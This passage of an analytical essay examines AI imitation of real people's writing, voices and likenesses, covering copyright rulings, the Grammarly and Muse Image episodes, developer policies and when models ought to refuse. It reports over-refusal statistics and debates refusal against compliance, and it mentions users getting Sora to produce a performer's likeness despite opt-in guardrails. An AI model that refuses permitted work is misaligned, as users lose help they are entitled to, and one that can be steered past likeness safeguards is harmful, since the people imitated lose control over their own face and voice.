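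ROSS lost even though its search engine did not show users the protected headnotes, because it had copied them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to replace Westlaw. An author could argue that a model fine-tuned on her novels to write more novels like them is closer to ROSS than to Claude.

She would have to overcome the court's description of the dispute as "an ordinary copyright case" and its remark that ROSS's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reach in generative AI cases almost immediately.

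The next major ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined lawsuits of the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Stein's decision was still pending in November.

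Many of the briefs address the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that training is not transformative at all and that developers can already buy licences. Writers are on both sides. The Authors Alliance, which supports fair use, warns in its brief that a rule against dilution would spread beyond AI because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). This worry is serious because a publisher that could sue over lost sales without any similarity between the books might next sue a prolific human imitator who had learned from photocopies.

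### Grammarly's borrowed experts

In August 2025 the writing tool Grammarly launched a feature called Expert Review for subscribers who paid around $12 a month. According to FindLaw, which drew on a later complaint, the software displayed a message that it was finding experts to review the user's text, then messages such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" with a short biography. Angwin is an investigative journalist who writes about privacy. Other names included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

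None of the experts listed appears to have given permission. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, said that it mentioned them "because their published works are publicly available", according to thehuman2ai's summary of reporting by Nieman Lab. This reasoning treats the public availability of a person's work as a licence to use their name.

Angwin filed a proposed class action in New York on 11 March 2026 on behalf of the hundreds of people whose names she says the company used. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that she accused Superhuman of preventing her from controlling the commercial use of her name, which is a right-of-publicity claim. Gizmodo reports that Grammarly withdrew the feature the same day. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* reports that the complaint also accuses the company of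 using the experts' public work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give".

Grammarly put Angwin's name on judgments she never made, about texts she never read. Whether the advice sounded like her hardly matters here. She would have had no such complaint if Grammarly had suggested the same edits under its own name, even if its model had learned from her articles. The company could also have quoted advice she really published, as writing teachers do with Stephen King's. Readers rely on names to know who stands behind a piece of advice, and the fact that Angwin's articles were public did not mean she stood behind Grammarly's advice.

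People can also copy someone's style without using their name. A newcomer who publishes a novel in Rushdie's style under their own name misleads nobody about who wrote it. But people often copy both the style and the name, as when a user asks an AI for "a post by Mira" and publishes it as hers.

### Chatbots built from one person's writings

A chatbot that answers as a particular person usually uses the person's name and imitates their manner and opinions. Developers can build one by fine-tuning a model on the person's writings. A simpler method, which needs no further training, is to have software search those writings for passages related to a question, add them to the prompt and tell the model to reply in the first person.

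With the philosopher Daniel Dennett's agreement, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works in an early test of imitation, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer about half the time, while guessing would have been right a fifth of the time. Ordinary participants did little better than chance.

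So even a model from before ChatGPT could often generate claims that readers mistook for a philosopher's, at least in short answers. That makes it a poor guide to what Dennett thought, because its mistakes are hardest to spot for the people who most need a guide.

Some developers have built chatbots from a person's work without asking first. In 2023, a developer recovering from a break-up built one from the podcasts and writings of the psychotherapist Esther Perel. A team led by a former student of the psychologist Martin Seligman did much the same with Seligman's works. Seligman later approved of the result, but the team could have sought his approval before starting.

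A tool that finds and quotes Mira's posts would be a search engine for her blog. A bot called "Ask Mira" would have to go beyond those posts when someone asked about a dish she has never cooked. If a reader with Mira's illness asked the bot what was safe to eat, the answer would carry her authority and might be wrong. In the EU, the bot's developer could not describe her personal data as incidental, because the product's purpose is to imitate her.

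The maker of a bot that imitates a person's style should need that person's consent if others can use the bot. Criticism and parody deserve an exception, as they do for voices, if nobody is likely to mistake the bot for the person. A private study aid built from a dead philosopher's books is harder to object to.

### Human borrowing and machine borrowing

Imitation is an ordinary part of learning an art. Marcel Proust wrote pastiches of Balzac and Flaubert, partly to rid his own prose of their rhythms. Raymond Chandler taught himself to write crime fiction by rewriting a story by Erle Stanley Gardner. So many later writers imitated Chandler that his style became a genre. A right to control style would have blocked much of this imitation and favoured the first writers to publish in a style over better writers who came later.

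Defenders of AI imitation can fairly add that some human borrowing is quick and uncreative. Publishers, for example, have long commissioned cheap books that imitate the latest bestseller.

However, most human imitators are slow, and they tend to drift away from the people they imitate, as Chandler did, because they have experiences and tastes of their own. A fine-tuned model is fast and doesn't drift in this way. It can produce a thousand imitations for whoever has paid for it while the author is still writing her next book.

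The speed and volume of AI imitation wrong someone only when the output replaces the work of the person it draws on. A model could write ten thousand sonnets in Shakespeare's manner without reducing any living writer's income. A general model trained on a thousand food writers does not replace any particular one of them by imitation. But a company that fine-tunes a model on one living writer to sell substitutes for her writing has singled her out and built its product from her work, so it should ask her first, however courts rule on fair use. Someone who pastes five of a friend's posts into a chatbot to write a funny toast for her birthday does not need a licence.

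Labelling might help in less clear cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make fair use depend on prominently disclosing that a text came from AI. But the readers in their experiment weren't told which texts came from AI, so it cannot show whether a label would change what people choose. Some buyers might still choose the AI version if it cost much less.

### Does Mira have a weaker claim than a famous author?

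Chhabria thought that famous authors had less to fear from dilution, because people who want an Agatha Christie novel won't accept an AI-written mystery instead. But he thought that large numbers of AI books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that if readers like AI emulations of distinctive authors, those authors face considerable competition too. Their experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because it removed the author's name from the cover, and that name is what protects a famous author.

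By this reasoning, Mira is more exposed than Christie would be. Few people search for her by name, and most of her visitors want practical information, such as how long to cook lentils. She can lose those visitors to a model that sounds nothing like her. A famous novelist can cite a publisher's advance and a sales record, but Mira's style has little market value of its own, so she would find it hard to prove that an imitation of it, rather than AI recipes in general, cost her money.

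Mira's claim is stronger where it concerns her as a person. Her posts describe her family, her kitchen and her illness, and an imitation is likely to invent more details about them. Readers of a fake Atwood text can check with her publisher, and newspapers would report the fraud. Mira has no publisher or press coverage to expose a fake, so her sister or a customer might believe a post written in her style. Imitating her is also harder to excuse as comment on a public figure, since she has no public role.

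## Should models refuse to imitate an individual when the law permits it?

The law permits a great deal of imitation. Copyright does not cover style, and legal protection for a person's voice or face depends on where they live and often on how famous they are. Developers can still make their models refuse, and large developers already do in some cases, but their rules differ, and a single company's documents are sometimes inconsistent.

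### The rules developers publish

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid impersonation. They also forbid using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That rule covers a realistic video of a president resigning but not an obvious cartoon of him. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter. Customers may not use the image and video tools to reproduce anyone's likeness without express consent, which, taken literally, forbids even the cartoon. They need the same consent to reproduce a voice with Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

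Those documents bind customers, while the Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) requires models to respect creators and their intellectual property. This is a "root" rule, which neither users nor outside developers can override. But the rule's two examples concern song lyrics and paywalled articles, so how a model responds to a request for a story in a living author's style depends on how it interprets a general instruction.

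The Model Spec is clearer about privacy, where it forbids models to give out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI therefore rejects the argument that public availability licenses its models to disclose such information, although it trains them on publicly available data.

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement than on detailed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". This rules out helping a scammer pose as Mira, but an honest pastiche of her blog deceives nobody. Anthropic's usage policy also bans impersonation. The policy applies equally to people who use Claude through another company's app, according to ConductAtlas' tracking page, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

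The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans impersonating anyone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. The rule therefore allows labelled imitations.

Adobe has a much blunter rule for people who sell AI images through its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars them from putting the names of artists or known people in their prompts, titles or keywords, and also bars phrases such as "in the style of".

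Voice companies also have rules, such as Typecast's *Usage policy*, which bans harassment with AI voices and the unauthorised impersonation of political figures. Such a ban does little unless the company checks whose voice a customer is copying. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in early 2025, and four let its researchers clone a speaker from public audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Of the other two, Descript made users record a spoken consent statement, and Resemble AI asked for audio recorded on the spot. Someone with only Mira's podcast would find either check much harder to pass than a tick box.

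### Studio Ghibli, Sora and Muse Image

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) said the generator would refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* points out that OpenAI had said the same about an earlier generator in 2023.

Within days, users had filled social media with pictures of themselves in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that company policies prevented the tool from directly mimicking any living artist's work. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* noted that Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's most famous director, was still alive. OpenAI told reporters that it refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio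 styles. This distinction is weak when people associate the studio's look so closely with Miyazaki.

OpenAI's more recent image documents, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* from April 2026 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* from September, do not mention artists' styles or contain a rule about living artists. OpenAI may still refuse requests to imitate a living artist's style, but an illustrator could not find that out from these documents.

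OpenAI's video app, Sora, was supposed to require performers to opt in before anyone could copy their voice or likeness. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users still generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch in autumn 2025. Cranston went to his union, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and the main talent agencies on better protection.

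OpenAI at first had no such rule for dead people. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes* describes one in which he makes monkey noises during his "I have a dream" speech. OpenAI paused depictions of King after his estate complained. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), it acknowledged "strong free speech interests" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

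Meta tried the opposite rule in July 2026. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Image feature let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in AI images. Meta did not notify people when others used their likenesses, and anyone who objected had to opt out. This was close to a pure application of the licence argument, because a stranger needed no permission beyond the account being public. Meta said the tool had built-in protections, but it withdrew the feature after an uproar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*.

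### Do products follow the rules?

OpenAI has published several tests of whether its products follow its rules. For its 2025 image generator, it compared a version protected only by automatic filters with one in which the chat model could also refuse requests. OpenAI scored both versions on how often they avoided producing forbidden images and how often they allowed acceptable requests.

| Test prompts | Avoided forbidden images: filters only | With chat refusals | Avoided wrongful refusals: filters only | With chat refusals |
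|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers trying to get round the rules | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically for the same purpose | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Modelled on real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat refusals improved safety slightly but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On realistic prompts, they barely changed either measure.

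Later tests had better results. For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader classified 685 of them as violations, and the safeguards caught all but 27 of those. The September card reports results by category. One category includes compromising depictions of real people, religious figures, and attempts to trick the system. In that category, the main new model would have shown users a forbidden image for 1.64% of prompts.

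For text, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. It used 596 short conversations covering 225 points, and another model graded the replies. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. With fewer than three conversations per point on average, the test could provide very little evidence about imitation, even if some conversations involved it. The prompts were also everyday requests, not attempts to deceive the model.

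None of these tests gives a separate figure for imitating a person. They also measure only whether OpenAI's products follow OpenAI's rules, so a picture in a living illustrator's style counts as a success if the rules allow it. The Cranston footage is a single case, but it is more direct evidence about likeness rules than any of the percentages.

### Reasons to refuse

An imitation takes away some of a person's control over how they appear to others. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter argues that the distinctive wrong is using someone's image or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She does not consider deepfakes wrong in themselves. An actor quoted by MPR News (2025) had similar concerns about seeing an unauthorised image in circulation and losing control of the performance.

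People do not control how others portray them, since biographers, cartoonists and resentful former employees do not need permission. But readers of a biography know that the judgements are the biographer's, whereas a realistic imitation makes the subject appear to speak for herself. The argument that people should control imitations of themselves is therefore strong for voices, faces and messages that seem to come from them, and weak for a short story that only has the rhythm of their prose.

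A simpler reason to refuse is that the imitation may be used to deceive people. Defenders of compliance can argue that the model deceives nobody, since its user knows where the text came from, and that the liar is whoever passes it off as real, which fraud law already covers. That person does deserve most of the blame, but victims often cannot find them, while the developer can sometimes prevent the fake with little effort. The developer should therefore take precautions even if it isn't guilty of the fraud, just as a locksmith should ask whose house a key opens before cutting it from a photograph.

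A person's own work can also help to produce her replacement. This is a serious objection when a company sells substitutes for one living writer's work, but refusing imitation requests in chat is a poor way to address it. In the experiment with fifty authors, trained writers preferred AI imitations to human ones only when the model had been fine-tuned. A developer worried about replacement should check the files its customers upload for fine-tuning before it blocks authors' names in conversations.

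Finally, decent people decline to do many things that the law allows. A ghostwriter could lawfully write affectionate letters to a client in the voice of the woman who left him, but a decent one would probably refuse. Arguably, companies should hold their chatbots to the same standard. One objection is that the ghostwriter decides only for herself, and the client can find another. A refusal built into a popular chatbot applies to millions of people at once, so it works more like a regulation, but one that no legislature has voted on.

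### Reasons to comply

A lot of worthwhile work needs imitation. A student who asks for a paragraph in Hemingway's style may see at once what Hemingway's short sentences do. A critic can show that a columnist writes to a formula by using it to generate another column. Parody works only if readers recognise the target.

Supporters of refusal would make exceptions for these uses, but software would have to recognise them, and it would make mistakes. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art differently from photorealistic pictures when it limits images of public figures. The request seems reasonable, because hardly anyone would mistake an oil painting for a news photograph.

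Nobody owns a style, so any argument for refusal that treats Mira's manner as her property fails. The argument from deception does not depend on ownership, since a man who telephones his neighbour's bank in the neighbour's voice does wrong whether or not anyone can own a voice.

Another objection is that refusals fall on honest users. People with bad intentions can switch to an open model and run it on their own computers without the developer's filters, while the student with the Hemingway exercise is refused. OpenAI's figures partly support this objection, but the extra burden on honest users was tiny on realistic prompts. Those figures cover every kind of forbidden image, so the burden could be higher for imitation.

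The availability of open models is also a weaker argument against refusal than it looks, because convenience affects what people do. Muse Image provoked an uproar simply by making AI pictures of real people easier to produce, though the Heritage Foundation observed that it gave users no new technological function. Someone angry with a former partner may type a request into a chatbot late at night but never install an open model. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured how often people give up after a refusal, but inconvenience often deters people in other areas of life.

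The most serious objection is that refusal gives AI labs too much power. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025), who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the company's move away from blanket refusals. She argued that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create, and that broad restrictions always feel safest because nobody sees the jokes and useful ideas they prevent. For public figures, she preferred an opt-out list to having OpenAI decide who was "important enough" to protect.

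Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* describes a more political danger, that a president who disliked how an image generator portrayed him could pressure the company that runs it. The article adds that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, already won't show Musk at his current age or weight. Likeness rules that let powerful people veto jokes about themselves do more harm than most of those jokes.

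But a company that always complies has also made a rule. When Meta built Muse Image, it decided for every adult with a public account that strangers could use their faces. Developers have to choose either way, so the objection about power is about which requests they should refuse. It is a strong argument against refusing political satire, but a very weak one against refusing to put Mira's voice in an advertisement she has never heard of. It is also a good reason to publish the rules in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

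### Four policies and six cases

A developer could adopt one of four policies:

- always comply with requests that the law permits
- refuse whenever a request names a real person, as Adobe does for its stock library
- refuse unless the person has consented, as OpenAI's service terms require for likenesses
- judge each request by its circumstances

Here is how a model that followed each policy would probably respond to six requests.

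| Request | Always comply | Refuse on a name | Refuse without consent | Judge by circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastiche of a dead novelist | Complies | Refuses | Refuses, unless an estate agrees | Complies |
| Satire of a head of state | Complies | Refuses | Refuses | Complies, unless people could take it for real |
| A living illustrator's style, for sale | Complies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
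| Mira's voice in an advertisement | Complies where the law allows | Complies if the clip has no name on it | Refuses, unless Mira agrees | Refuses, unless Mira agrees |
| An ex-partner's private messages | Complies | Complies if the messages contain no name | Refuses | Refuses to write anything that could pass as real |
| The user's own writing | Complies | Refuses if users give their own names | Complies, if it believes the user | Complies, unless something looks wrong |

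Jane Austen died in 1817, and a new scene in her manner harms nobody. A policy of refusing without consent would still block it, because there is nobody to ask. Developers could turn to estates, as OpenAI did with Martin Luther King Jr.'s, but PC Gamer quotes the objection that many dead people have no well-known, well-resourced estate to represent them. Other imitations of the dead can do harm. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that the King videos were realistic and humiliating, and that his daughter Bernice had to ask people on social media to stop.

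Satire of a head of state is the clearest case for imitating someone without consent. A comic monologue or a cartoon is safe, but a realistic recording of the head of state announcing a war is dangerous even if meant as a joke. A developer that read OpenAI's service terms literally would refuse both the cartoon and the recording. OpenAI did not seem to want that in 2025, when it argued that depicting public figures could help satirical and political speech.

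The illustrator's case is the hardest of the six. Suppose a shop owner asks for thirty greeting cards in the style of a living illustrator whose own cards sell for four pounds each. The law mostly permits this, and the shop owner could hire a human imitator instead. But the cards are meant to take the illustrator's customers, and the shop owner names her because those customers want her work. A model should decline to make the series and offer to help develop a different look. It should help a student who wants one picture in the same style to study the illustrator's use of colour. Judging by circumstances has a real weakness, because a shop owner who doesn't mention the shop will get the cards anyway.

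Whether a model should clone Mira's voice for an advertisement depends on her consent. A clone can spare her a day in the studio if she has agreed to advertise a saucepan. Without her agreement, her listeners would wrongly believe that she recommends something she may never have used. Refusing requests that name her would not reliably prevent this, because an advertiser can upload a clip without saying who is speaking. A model that always complied would leave her with only the protection her local law provides.

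A user might paste two years of an ex-partner's texts into a model and ask it to write as her. Those texts were never public, so the argument that public availability licenses imitation doesn't apply. He may only want to rehearse a difficult conversation about their children, but he may also want to fabricate evidence for a custody dispute, or to keep talking to an imitation of her after she has stopped replying.

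The Model Spec lets models translate or summarise sensitive material that a user supplies, but tells them not to add disallowed content. By the same reasoning, a model could summarise the messages but should not write new ones that could pass as hers. It can still help him plan what to say, and can raise the objections she is likely to make without copying how she writes.

Imitating a user's own writing is probably the most common of these requests and the least troubling. People want emails that sound like them, and a filter on names would wrongly stop a user from asking for a post in her own style by name. But anyone can claim to be the author. In the Model Spec, OpenAI worried about a similar problem with political persuasion, that people could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. For an ordinary email, the stakes are too low to justify demanding proof. If the user asks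 for a message in "my" style telling a bank to change an account number, the model should be suspicious. Voice generators should always ask for proof, because a convincing clone can do much more damage than a paragraph of text.

Judging each request by its circumstances gives the best answers in all six cases, but it has drawbacks that don't show up in a table of clear examples. Users cannot predict what a model will do. Two people with the same request may get different answers because one explained it better, and a good liar can get nearly anything. A consent rule is cruder, but it is harder to persuade a model to break it.

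The two policies suit different kinds of imitation. Developers should require consent for realistic voices and faces, except in unmistakable satire or criticism. For writing and drawing, models should help by default and refuse when the result could pass as a real person's own words or when a user wants to sell substitutes for a living person's work. Jang would probably find the rule about substitutes too restrictive, and some illustrators would find it far too weak.

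### Which factors decide the cases

Consent settles more cases than any other consideration. Someone who agrees to be imitated has little to complain about, though imitation without consent may still be acceptable, as satire and pastiche show. Consent also does not permit anyone to deceive third parties. A politician who licenses a clone of his voice for telephone calls should still tell voters that they are not talking to him.

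Deception is the main reason to refuse to imitate someone who has not consented. It is also why voices and photographs need stricter rules than prose, since people treat a voice as proof of who is speaking.

An imitation can misrepresent a person only if someone could connect it with them, though it might still use their work unfairly if nobody could. The presence of a name is a poor test of whether a person is identifiable. Friends would recognise the person's voice without a name, and using a dead novelist's name in a prompt harms no one.

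Substitution matters only for living people whose income depends on the work in question, and mainly when the user has picked out one of them. It explains the greeting cards case. Among the other five cases, it plays a minor role in the advertisement, where a clone may deprive Mira of a fee, and no role in the rest.

A public role gives others more freedom to comment on someone and mock him, but not to sell things with his voice. A head of state has as good a claim as Mira not to be used in a saucepan advertisement.

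Whether an imitation is morally acceptable often depends on its purpose, as with the two reasons for imitating an ex-partner. But purpose is the factor a model is least able to check, so a developer should give more weight to the harm the output could do if misused than to the user's stated purpose.

Whether the source was public has almost no bearing on whether a model should refuse to imitate someone. Austen's novels and Mira's podcast are equally easy to find, yet imitating Austen is harmless while imitating Mira needs permission.

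### Alternatives to refusal

Developers often have alternatives to refusing, the most common of which is labelling the output. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to its images and now adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. It uses more than one method because, as it acknowledges, there is no single solution. A screenshot can remove the metadata, and people need software to detect the watermark.

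Labels also deal only with deception. A video of King making monkey noises is humiliating even if it is labelled as AI-generated, and a buyer who wants a cheap greeting card may not care who drew it, so the artist can still lose the sale.

A model can also describe a style instead of using the artist's name. If a user asks for a picture in an illustrator's style, the model could suggest loose ink lines, muted greens and a low viewpoint, and let the user choose. A student may learn more from this than from the imitation. This protects the illustrator only partly, because a sufficiently detailed description produces the same picture, but it does keep her name off the result. Adobe's ban on names in titles and keywords has the same practical benefit, since a customer who searches for the illustrator will not find a page of imitations.

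Another possibility is to let the person being imitated decide. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes a later set of rules for Sora that took this approach. People who had created a digital character from their own appearance and voice could choose who used it and withdraw that permission later. The same rules let users upload pictures of other people if they declared that those people had consented. This protects people much less than letting them choose for themselves, because OpenAI has only the user's word that they consented.

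An opt-out list would be of limited use to Mira. Jang's list was open to anyone whom OpenAI's models could depict, but a model that has never learned what Mira looks like cannot draw her from her name. It can draw her if a user uploads her friend's photograph, and a list of names would not prevent that. One of Jang's readers asked her about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

Biometric Update reports that YouTube is extending a tool that detects people's likenesses in videos so that they can request removal. The tool is for creators in YouTube's partner programme, which a small podcaster may not have joined, and it finds a video only after someone has uploaded it. But it can also find fakes made with open models, which refusals by OpenAI or Google cannot prevent.

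Asking the person first would be better, and sometimes it would be easy. Meta already had a way to reach every Instagram user whose face Muse Image offered to strangers. It could have told Mira that someone wanted to put her in a picture, then waited for her answer.
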